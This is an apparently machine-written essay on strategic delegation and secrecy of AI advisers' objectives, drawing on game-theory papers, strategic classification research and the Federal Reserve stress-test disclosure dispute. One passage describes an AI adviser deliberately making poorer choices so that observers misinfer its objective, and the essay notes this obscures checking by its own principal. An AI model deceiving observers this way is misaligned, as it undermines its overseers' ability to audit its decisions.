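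Firm 2's owner can do the same. If firm 2's credit is s, firm 1's best credit is (12 − s)/4, which is 3 when firm 2 has none and 2.4 when firm 2 also sets 2.4. When both set 2.4, each firm earns less than it did without credits, and customers benefit from the lower price. A firm that dropped its credit while the other kept 2.4 would earn even less, 10.24.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, managers are rewarded for sales revenue instead of units sold. That contract would change nothing here, because revenue equals profit when a firm has no costs. But their formulas for firms with costs give the same 16 and 11.52 when the highest price anyone would pay exceeds the unit cost by 12.

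### The same eagerness in a purchase

A credit of 3 in the adviser's objective helps a firm in this market but can hurt a buyer. Suppose a buyer values a good at 10, and the seller, whose cost is 4, makes a single final offer. An adviser whose objective is only the buyer's gain will accept any price up to 10, so the seller charges 10. If the adviser also gets a credit of 3 for closing a deal, it will accept any price up to 13. A seller who knows this charges 13, and the buyer loses 3.

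If a good is worth 10 to the buyer, an adviser known to require a margin of 3 refuses any price above 7, so the seller charges 7 and the buyer gains 3. Requiring this margin is equivalent to subtracting 3 from the adviser's score whenever a deal closes.

| Adviser's objective | If the seller knows it | If the seller expects an adviser without a distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain only | Price 10, buyer gains 0 | Price 10, buyer gains 0 |
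| Credit of 3 for closing | Price 13, buyer loses 3 | Price 10, buyer gains 0 |
| Required margin of 3 | Price 7, buyer gains 3 | Offer of 10 refused, buyer gains 0 |

The seller must know about the closing credit for it to do harm and about the margin for it to do good, so a procurement department that wants to keep the credit quiet should want to advertise the margin.

A margin also prevents some deals. If the seller's cost were 8, it would not sell at 7, and a sale worth 2 to the two sides combined would not happen. This buyer would lose nothing, because the seller would otherwise have charged 10. But if the two would otherwise have agreed on 9, the margin would cost the buyer 1.

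The best margin depends on how much the buyer knows about costs. If the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a margin of 3 leads to a deal 70% of the time and an average gain of 2.1. A margin of 5 leads to a deal only 50% of the time but raises the average gain to 2.5. With a margin of 7, the average gain falls back to 2.1.

### Why some distortion nearly always helps

The two examples illustrate a general result. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of the distortion benefits the player if the others can see it. The amount may be negative, as with the credit for closing deals, where the useful amount was −3.

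A distortion of the agent's objective changes both what the agent does and how the other side responds. The agent was already doing the best it could for the principal given the other side's behaviour, so a slight change in its actions loses the principal almost nothing. But the other side was not choosing what is best for the principal, so a slight change in its behaviour usually matters.

A secret sales credit of 0.1 per unit lowers firm 1's profit from 16 by 0.0025. If the credit is public, firm 2 cuts its output by about 0.03, and firm 1's profit rises by 0.13. As the public credit grows, so does the harm from overproduction. At a credit of 6, this harm cancels the gain and firm 1 earns 16 again. Above 6, firm 1 would earn more with no credit.

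Heifetz and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people who simply maximise their own payoff would, through evolution, drive out those with traits such as altruism, spite or overconfidence. They found that this generally doesn't happen, and they point out that the same proof applies to hired representatives. The proof covers games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as a quantity, so it doesn't strictly cover a seller's final offer, which the adviser can only accept or refuse. It also shows only that a useful distortion exists, and a principal that distorts the adviser's objective in the wrong direction, or too far in the right one, ends up worse off.

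"Almost every" also leaves out zero-sum games, which rivals may care about. In these games the principal's gain is always exactly the rival's loss, so the rival is already doing the worst it can to the principal. A known distortion cannot help the principal, and it may give the rival something to exploit. Two states that contest a strip of land and want nothing else from each other are close to this case. Most trade and arms negotiations are different because both sides prefer some agreements to none.

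A known false belief can work like a distorted objective. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) studies players who misjudge what the other side will do and gain from it. Suppose firm 1's adviser maximises profit but is convinced that firm 2 will produce nothing. It produces 6, firm 2 responds with 3, and firm 1 earns 18, the same as with the public credit of 3. This works only if the adviser keeps its false belief. If it learned from the first month's figures that firm 2 produces 3, it would cut output to 4.5, and the advantage would begin to disappear.

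Research on AI agents mostly treats a gap between an agent's objective and its principal's as a fault. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), for instance, class it as a control problem in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* and measure how such gaps affect principals whose agents deal with each other. They deliberately leave out how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. These responses are the source of every gain described in this section.

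### When the other side cannot see the objective

A principal gets nothing from a commitment the other side doesn't know about. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) finds that a contract outsiders cannot see generally fails to commit an agent if everyone knows both that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing the agent and that the agent and principal feel the same about income and effort. The set of possible equilibrium outcomes is then the same as if the principals had played for themselves.

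In the two-firm example, firm 2 will reason that firm 1 has probably not set a secret credit, because one would only lower firm 1's profit. Firm 2 would also have no reason to believe an announced credit, since firm 1 could announce one that it never gave.

Katz adds that his conditions will typically not hold. If everyone in an industry knows that salespeople work hard only on commission, rivals can expect a firm's salespeople to sell aggressively without having seen their contracts. An AI adviser doesn't need a commission, but its developer may have trained the same habits into it for every customer. If a commercial model were known for never accepting a price above its limit, a buyer using it could gain from that reputation without proving what instructions it had given the model.

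Hiring an agent may itself be informative, even if its contract is secret. In Koçkesen and Ok's *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002), one player offers the other either $1 or $5 out of $6. The second player would accept $1 if he answered for himself, but he could pay an agent whose contract rewards it for refusing $1. The proposer cannot see the contract but can see that there is an agent, and may ask why anyone would pay for an agent that accepts $1. If the proposer concludes that the contract must reward refusing $1, the proposer offers $5.

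This inference would be weaker with AI. Governments and firms have many reasons to use an AI adviser, including saving staff time, so its use is weak evidence that its instructions are tough. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the principal cannot renegotiate the contract after play begins.

### When the other side sees it imperfectly

A known objective might not strengthen the principal if rivals have a good but imperfect view of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that the slightest noise in what the second player observes can eliminate the first player's advantage.

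Suppose firm 2 gets a report on firm 1's credit that is right 99% of the time. If firm 2 is sure that firm 1 has no credit, it will treat a report of a credit as one of the rare errors and go on producing 4. A real credit would then lower firm 1's profit to 13.75, so firm 1 doesn't set one. If firm 2 is sure that the credit is 3, it will produce 3 regardless of the report. Firm 1 could then drop the credit, produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, which would make firm 2's belief wrong, so the only stable expectation is that there is no credit.

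This argument assumes that firm 2 is certain what firm 1 will do before reading the report. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that the result depends on ruling out random choices. If firm 1 might or might not set the credit, firm 2 has a reason to take the report seriously, and when the noise is small, one equilibrium is close to the one with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reach a similar conclusion for nearly all games of this kind. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a laboratory test, varied the quality of the second player's information and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A little noise therefore probably matters less than Bagwell's result suggests.

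The effort of checking may be a bigger problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first player's choice leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A counterparty that thinks it already knows the answer won't bother to check, and the principal can then do as it likes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, instead finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the second player chooses how much to spend on a precise view. But a small supplier would not check an adviser's objective if that took a team of engineers several months, so a one-page rule would serve the principal better than a large file of model weights.

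The other side also has to understand what it sees and act on it. In the simulated car sales described earlier, language models gained little from knowing the other side's priorities. Such a seller might read that an adviser refuses any price above 7 and ask for 10 anyway, and both sides would lose the deal.

### When firms compete on price

Firm 1 gained from an eager seller because the firms were choosing quantities, and a firm that expects its rival to produce more will produce less. When firms choose prices instead, a firm that expects its rival to charge less usually does better to charge less too.

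Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost nothing to make. Each firm's sales are 12, minus its own price, plus 0.8 times its rival's price. If each firm maximises its own profit, each charges 10 and earns 100.

| Firm 1's agent | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Gets a credit of 4.2 per unit sold | 7.5 | 9 | 87.75 | 81 |
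| Pays a charge of 4.2 per unit sold | 12.5 | 11 | 103.75 | 121 |

The credit starts a price war, while the charge makes the agent reluctant to sell, which encourages firm 2 to raise its price. Firm 2 gains more from the charge than firm 1 does, because it sells to the customers that firm 1's higher price drives away. If each owner chooses its best charge, both prices rise to about 13.6 and each firm earns about 126. Customers pay more, but both owners are better off than if neither had distorted its agent's objective, whereas in the quantity game both were worse off.

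Fershtman and Judd find that the same reversal holds generally. An owner therefore has to know what kind of competition the firm is in before choosing its agent's objective. That may be hard to tell in practice. An airline, for example, chooses both how many seats to fly and what to charge for them.

### Telling commitment from exposure

A known objective works as a useful commitment when the other side's best reply to it helps the principal, but it leaves the principal open to exploitation when that reply hurts. In the market-access example, if B knows that the adviser passes any country with 9 points, its best reply is to stage the change, and A loses 6. If B knows instead that an audit will catch staging more than half the time, its best reply is to reform, and A gains 3 before paying the inspectors.

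The principal also has to gain more from the rival's reply than it loses through its own agent's odd behaviour. In the quantity example, a credit of 7 per unit would lead firm 2 to cut its output to about 1.7, which helps firm 1. But firm 1 would produce so much that it earned only 14.4, less than with no credit.

When an adviser scores several things, the test applies to each one separately. Publishing the points it awards for decrees encourages B to issue decrees, but publishing a minimum level of market opening that the adviser always insists on may persuade B to open its market further than it had planned. The principal has to work out how its particular counterparty would best respond, since a minimum that persuades a country able to meet it may drive away one that would struggle to.

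### Making an AI adviser's objective credible

Fershtman and Judd assume that owners seldom change their managers' contracts, so rivals eventually learn them. But a principal can change an AI adviser's objective overnight and often has a motive to do so. Once firm 2 has settled on an output of 3, firm 1 would earn 20.25 instead of 18 by secretly cancelling the credit. A seller facing an adviser with a margin of 3 can offer a price of 8 and wait for someone at the buyer's firm to notice that the adviser is about to turn down a gain of 2.

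The buyer could make it costly to overrule the adviser, as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer. If overruling costs 1, the seller charges 9. The buyer then overrules the adviser, gains 1 on the purchase, pays 1 for overruling, and is no better off than with an ordinary adviser. Overruling has to cost at least 3 to hold the price at 7. In Schelling's example, the $5,000 forfeit likewise exceeds the $4,000 at stake.

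The recipient of the forfeit matters. Schelling notes that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If a trade ministry had to pay a fine to its own treasury for overruling an adviser, the state as a whole would lose nothing, so a foreign government would not take the fine very seriously. A penalty that the legislature controls would be harder to waive, at least while the legislature was out of session.

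The principal can also hand the decision to someone else. A government that wants to deter tax evasion has to threaten audits, but once most people have filed honest returns, it has little reason to pay for them. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show in a model that the government can do as well as if it were fully committed by giving authority over audits to a manager whose pay depends only on totals the public can see. The government does less well if it promises to meet the same totals itself. A has a similar problem with its reviews of B, because inspections look wasteful once B has probably reformed. A might hand the reviews to an independent agency that runs the adviser and publishes how many inspections it carries out.

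Outsiders would also need evidence that the published objective is the one in use. B could test a copy of the adviser's code, but A could be running a different version. A trusted third party could run the adviser and record every change and every overruled decision. A could also commit to a notice period for changes that is longer than a typical negotiation, so that B knew the objective would not change halfway through.

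For a firm with many suppliers, a record of past decisions may be the most practical evidence. Schelling observes that a party with many other negotiations can stake its reputation more convincingly, since a concession to one would encourage the rest to ask for the same. A purchasing program that deals with thousands of suppliers is in this position if they hear about each other's deals. A government that reviews a few dozen partners over a decade would take much longer to build such a record, and an election could make it irrelevant.

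Any of these arrangements makes mistakes harder to correct. If A cannot change its adviser quickly, it cannot respond quickly when a foreign bank offers to pay B's subsidies and closing the state bank is therefore no longer good evidence. A could lock in what the adviser will refuse and leave its officials free to revise how the adviser judges evidence. B would then worry that A might use a revision to escape its side of the deal, so A would probably have to let an outsider review the revisions as well.

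## What secrecy about the objective gains and costs

A principal that hides its adviser's objective gives up the benefits of commitment, hoping to make gaming harder. Many firms make this choice. Wang and colleagues note that the company behind the FICO credit score keeps its exact formula secret, and that Google keeps changing its secret ranking method to stop businesses from gaming it.

How much secrecy achieves depends on what the counterparty doesn't know. Suppose B knows that A's adviser counts decrees and that the pass mark is between 1 and 16, but doesn't know the exact number. B can guarantee a pass by issuing 16 decrees, which lowers its payoff by 3.2, when nine would have passed and lowered it by 1.8. Secrecy leaves B 1.4 worse off, but B still gets access worth 10 without reforming.

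Secrecy works better if B doesn't know what the adviser checks. Suppose there are ten possible signs of reform, the adviser checks only one, and faking a sign reduces B's payoff by 1.5. Each faked sign raises B's chance of passing by ten percentage points, which is worth only 1, so B loses by faking. Genuine reform reduces B's payoff by 7 but produces all ten signs, which together are worth 10, so B does better to reform.

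In these examples, B knows that it is uncertain about the adviser's objective and plans for that uncertainty. Real counterparties may instead settle on a wrong guess, and their mistakes can hurt the adviser too.

### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* compares a rule that everyone knows with the same rule when people have to guess it. The adviser designs the rule for people who know it, then hides it and hopes that their guesses will be close enough. The price of opacity is the resulting increase in errors:

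price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the adviser's rule and f̂ is what people think the rule is. The first term is the share of cases the adviser gets wrong when people respond to f̂, and the second is the share it gets wrong when they respond to f.

In the earlier case where access is worth only 1, a decree adds a point and costs 0.2, and countries deserve access if they start with at least 9 points. Countries will issue up to four decrees to pass, so a published pass mark of 13 sorts them all correctly. Now suppose A hides the pass mark, and every country's guess is wrong by one point.

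| Starting score | Guesses 12 | Knows it is 13 | Guesses 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Shows 12, refused | Stays at 8, refused | Stays at 8, refused |
| 9 | Shows 12, refused | Shows 13, accepted | Stays at 9, refused |
| 10 or 11 | Shows 12, refused | Shows 13, accepted | Shows 14, accepted |
| 12 | Stays at 12, refused | Shows 13, accepted | Shows 14, accepted |

If there is one country at each starting score from 0 to 19, a guess of 12 makes the adviser refuse four deserving countries out of 20, so the price of opacity is 20%. A guess of 14 does less harm because only the country on 9 points gives up.

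Pass marks of 12 and 13 give different results only for countries that show exactly 12 points. One country in twenty starts with that score. But countries aim for the lowest score they think will pass, so five of the twenty end up on 12, and four of those five deserve access. A small error in guessing the pass mark can therefore change the result for many more countries than the two rules would have treated differently before countries adjusted their scores.

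The paper proves that the price of opacity is positive, meaning that secrecy increases errors, whenever secrecy changes the result for more than twice the share of cases that the public rule gets wrong. Everyone whose result changes would have passed under the public rule but fails under the hidden one. Secrecy corrects any of those passes that would have been mistakes, but they can't outnumber the public rule's total mistakes. If the public rule is wrong in 5% of cases and secrecy changes the result in 20%, secrecy corrects errors in at most 5% of cases and adds errors in at least 15%, so the error rate rises by at least ten percentage points.

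Secrecy can harm a rule that already allows for gaming, but it can also reduce errors under a rule that doesn't. Suppose A's adviser doesn't allow for gaming and uses a pass mark of 9. If A publishes the pass mark, four undeserving countries with 5 to 8 points get in. If A hides it and everyone guesses 8, all four fall short and the adviser makes no mistakes.

An adviser that knew what people would guess could also adjust its hidden rule accordingly. The paper shows that the usual methods for designing a rule carry over to this case, but describes the case as less realistic. When A hides its rule, B's response also becomes harder to predict.

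The paper's experiments simulated the gaming. In the first, artificial applicants with scores drawn from a bell curve each studied between 4 and 4,096 earlier decisions to work out the rule. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when the applicants had seen only a few decisions, and by about 30 points when they had seen a hundred or more, even though their guesses about the rule were nearly right by then.

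The second experiment used 20,222 real applications to Prosper, a lending website, and let applicants change six features, such as how much of their card limit they used. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. The experiment used the website's own risk scores as the correct answers, rather than whether borrowers repaid. The effect can therefore arise with realistic data, but a real lender's loss could be quite different.

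### When publishing the rule improves behaviour

These comparisons treat every change people make as gaming. Wang and colleagues, whose hiring model appeared earlier, also consider changes that make applicants more productive. They assume that applicants never discover the hidden feature, which should favour secrecy, and they don't let the firm benefit from committing first. Publishing can still help the firm in two ways:

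- If talented applicants can improve the useful feature much more easily than others can, they improve it enough to stand out, and the firm hires only them.
- If their advantage is small, everyone improves it and the firm can't tell them apart. The firm still gains if the improvement raises productivity enough.

A firm may have more reason to publish its rule when the hidden feature predicts talent well. While the feature is secret, it already distinguishes talented applicants, so they have little reason to improve anything else. Suppose sincere reformers tend to file their trade statistics on time, and A's adviser secretly gives credit for this. If A publishes the rule, every country will file on time, and sincere ones will have to go further with their reforms to stand out. In most cases where the firm prefers to publish, though, the applicants prefer secrecy, because they have to make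 the extra effort.

Secrecy can also slow the learning of an adviser that makes many decisions in a row. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that corrects its rule as it discovers mistakes. People who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it.

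In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by the largest number of different starting profiles that people can disguise as the same one, depending on the situation. The first factor is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The delay occurs because people remember old rules. Suppose A's adviser has long counted decrees and then switches to counting stopped payments. With γ at 0.9, the old rule outweighs the new one in B's estimate until the adviser has completed seven reviews under the new rule. Until then, B may keep issuing decrees that no longer count.

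Shao and colleagues prove this only for decision-makers that don't randomise and that face a sequence of people chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible, so an ordinary adviser may do much better. Their model also assumes that old rules become public, so an adviser that never changed its rule could not keep it secret.

### Misleading an observer through the adviser's own choices

A principal that expects B to study its past decisions could make those decisions misleading. Krishnamurthy's work on radars, which explained how a drone's operator can infer what a radar is maximising, also describes a defence for the radar, called inverse inverse reinforcement learning. The radar calculates its best response to each of the drone's moves, then departs from it just enough that its true utility function fits the record poorly, while limiting how much performance it gives up.

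The three reviews from which B inferred the adviser's weights show the trade-off. If a stopped payment really counts for 2.5 decrees, the adviser's best choices in those reviews score 10, 6 and 5 points, or 21 in total.

| Adviser's choices | Points lost | What B infers a stopped payment is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice in every review | 0 | 2 to 3 decrees |
| Takes 4 decrees instead of 2 payments in review 3 | 1 | 1 to 2 decrees |
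| Also takes 4 decrees instead of 4 payments in review 1 | 7 | At most 1 decree |

The first deception lowers the adviser's score by 5% and gives B a range that excludes the truth. Moving B's estimate further lowers the score by a third. Small lies reduce the score only slightly because the adviser can tell them in close cases, where the second-best choice is almost as good as the best.

Neither deception would stop B from gaming. B would still prefer decrees unless it thought a stopped payment counted for more than ten of them. To give that impression, the adviser would have to turn down a country offering more than 20 decrees and take two stopped payments instead, scoring 5 points rather than more than 20. The adviser can hide the exact weights with little loss of points, but it would have to make very poor choices to change B's behaviour.

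Deliberately poor choices also make the adviser harder for A to check. An official who reviews the record will find unexplained mistakes, and so will an honest partner that uses the record to learn what A wants.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses models to estimate how much capital each of the largest US banks would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. There is an ongoing dispute over whether to publish these models. People run them, so the case is only an analogy for an AI adviser.

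Since 2020, the Federal Reserve's stress test results have helped set a requirement called the stress capital buffer. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve, explains that the buffer equals the projected fall in a bank's main capital ratio, from its starting level to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends. A bank that lowers its projected losses can therefore operate with less capital.

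For years, the Fed published its stress-test scenarios and some information about its models but withheld the full details. A letter from senators who oppose the new policy quotes the Fed's earlier reasons (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In 2019, the Fed warned that gaming could make the test misleading and lead large banks to hold similar assets. It later told a court that full disclosure could produce a "model monoculture", in which banks copied the Fed's models instead of developing their own.

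Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, demanding that it open its models and scenarios to public comment. The Fed had just announced that it would propose changes. Michelle Bowman, now its vice chair for supervision, later complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the equations, variables and assumptions of its stress-test models every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and any major changes to the models. It released the documentation for the 2026 models with the proposal, so banks had the details before anyone could comment on whether the Fed should disclose them.

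The Fed argued that publishing its models would let banks see how much capital each line of business required, plan ahead and lend more. Bowman has also stressed accountability and the chance for outsiders to find errors. The chance to find errors is probably the strongest argument for publication, because a bank can get unfair results from a hidden model for years without being able to show why.

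Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he expects banks to move into assets whose risk the models underestimate. He also expects more window dressing, like Lehman's at the end of each quarter, and temporary hedges that a bank could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks favour the same assets, a flaw in one model endangers the whole system.

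Barr also doubts that comments will correct errors evenly. Suppose a model contains ten errors of equal size, five that overstate losses and five that understate them, so it is about right on average. Banks have a reason to report only the errors that overstate losses. If the Fed fixes those, the model will understate losses, even though every correction was valid.

Some of Barr's objections are to making the models more lenient, not to publishing them. He calculates that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have made projected capital look about $115 billion higher. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset much of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. A regulator could make its models more lenient without publishing them, so the $115 billion figure does not measure the harm from publishing them. Barr says that the Fed acknowledged gaming would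 increase but didn't try to estimate by how much.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027, so that it could consider comments on the models before using them to set new requirements. Barr objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' capital fell less in the June test than in any since the 2020 reform. The smaller fall isn't evidence of gaming, because the banks may have become stronger, and Barr had already criticised that year's test as too mild.

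Campbell's (2026) *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* reports that the Fed adopted the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* says the rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, and Barr opposed them because he thought they would significantly weaken the test. The Fed expects the rules to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

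Banks with large trading businesses will now face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This makes gaming somewhat harder, since a hedge against one shock may not help with the other. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's last two results, which spreads the effect of gaming over two years but doesn't reduce the total. If a bank hides a loss of one percentage point in a single year, its buffer will be half a point too low for two years instead of one point too low for one year.

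Full disclosure has one precedent. According to the senators' letter, from 2002 a federal regulator tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with fully published models. Both companies passed before the 2008 crisis, then needed a $187.5 billion rescue. But the letter also calls those tests stagnant and their assumptions stale, and a secret test with the same assumptions could have missed the same risks.

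In Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams's model in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, banks game a published test, but a secret test can discourage them from making useful investments because they fear failing. Suppose a bank would gain 2 from a sound loan if the loan passed the regulator's test and lose 6 if it failed. If the bank thinks the loan has a 60% chance of passing, it expects to lose 1.2, so it doesn't lend. An easier test that raised the chance to 80% would give the bank an expected gain of 0.4, but would also let through more bad loans.

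Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best even when the regulator can make a secret test easier, for instance if capital shortfalls are not very costly. Secrecy about the objective of A's adviser could discourage honest partners in the same way. If B wanted to replace its export subsidies with training grants but thought the adviser might count the grants as new subsidies, B might keep the export subsidies.

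### When an adviser cannot stay silent

An adviser may also find it hard to keep a secret when revealing it would immediately help its principal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system helps a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows the defender's strength and can publish proof of it that the attacker can check. The payoffs depend on that strength and on what the attacker does.

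| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender gets 0, attacker −2 | Defender gets −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender gets 2, attacker 1 | Defender gets 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender gets 3, attacker 2 | Defender gets 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker can't tell how strong the defender is. The attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from no attack, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2.

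The AI reveals proof of strength when the defender is strong, because this prevents an attack and raises the defender's payoff to 3. The attacker then knows that any defender that offers no proof is weak, and launches a major attack on it. The defender's average payoff falls to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, even though the AI tells no lies and chooses each message to help the defender.

This is the unravelling argument from the discussion of verifiable evidence, but here it harms the party that discloses. The defender would do better if the AI could commit to never revealing its strength. Mattsson and colleagues give an example in which even private advice lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2, because the attacker knows the defender will be well informed and acts on that knowledge.

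Mattsson and colleagues prove only that such cases exist. With the payoffs in the table, disclosure would help on average if more than three quarters of defenders were weak, because the attacker would otherwise launch a major attack on everyone. But a state that lets an AI adviser publish reassuring facts about its defences should consider what rivals will infer when the adviser publishes nothing.

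### Leaks, insiders and accountability

Some people usually learn more about a secret rule than others do. Members of the public have pooled their own data to work out how SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system, calculates its scores. A state could learn about a secret rule by hiring a former official or comparing notes with allies that have been through a review.

When a secret objective leaks unevenly, the well connected benefit. In the Prosper experiment, *Strategic Classification in the Dark* estimates that when applicants had seen few decisions, secrecy led the lender to refuse about half of the deserving applicants it would otherwise have accepted. In one simulated case, most of an applicant's contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and lost a loan she would have received had she left it alone. Similarly, in the pass-mark example, a country on 9 points with a source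 inside A's ministry would get access by issuing four decrees, while the same country without a source might guess that the pass mark was 12 and fail.

Secrecy also makes the adviser's mistakes harder to correct. If A's adviser refuses B because of an error in its data, B can't point to the error, and A's own legislature may not know what to ask. A could let an independent reviewer examine the rule in confidence, although the reviewer might leak it. If A gave reasons for each refusal, B could correct mistakes more easily but would also learn what to fake next time.

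A can publish a secret rule later, but it can't undo publication because B will already know the rule. Barr made the same point about the stress-test models. If A is unsure how B will respond, it could first publish its minimum conditions and the penalties for staging, and keep the scoring weights confidential while it watches what B does.

A can often get the main benefit of secrecy without a secret rule. In the example with ten signs of reform, A could publish all ten and announce that the adviser will check one at random. Each sign B faked would have the same one in ten chance of being the one that counts, so B would still do better to reform. A would have to keep only the draw secret, and could make it after B had submitted its evidence. If an official leaked the draw, it would compromise only that review, whereas a leaked formula would help every partner until A replaced it.
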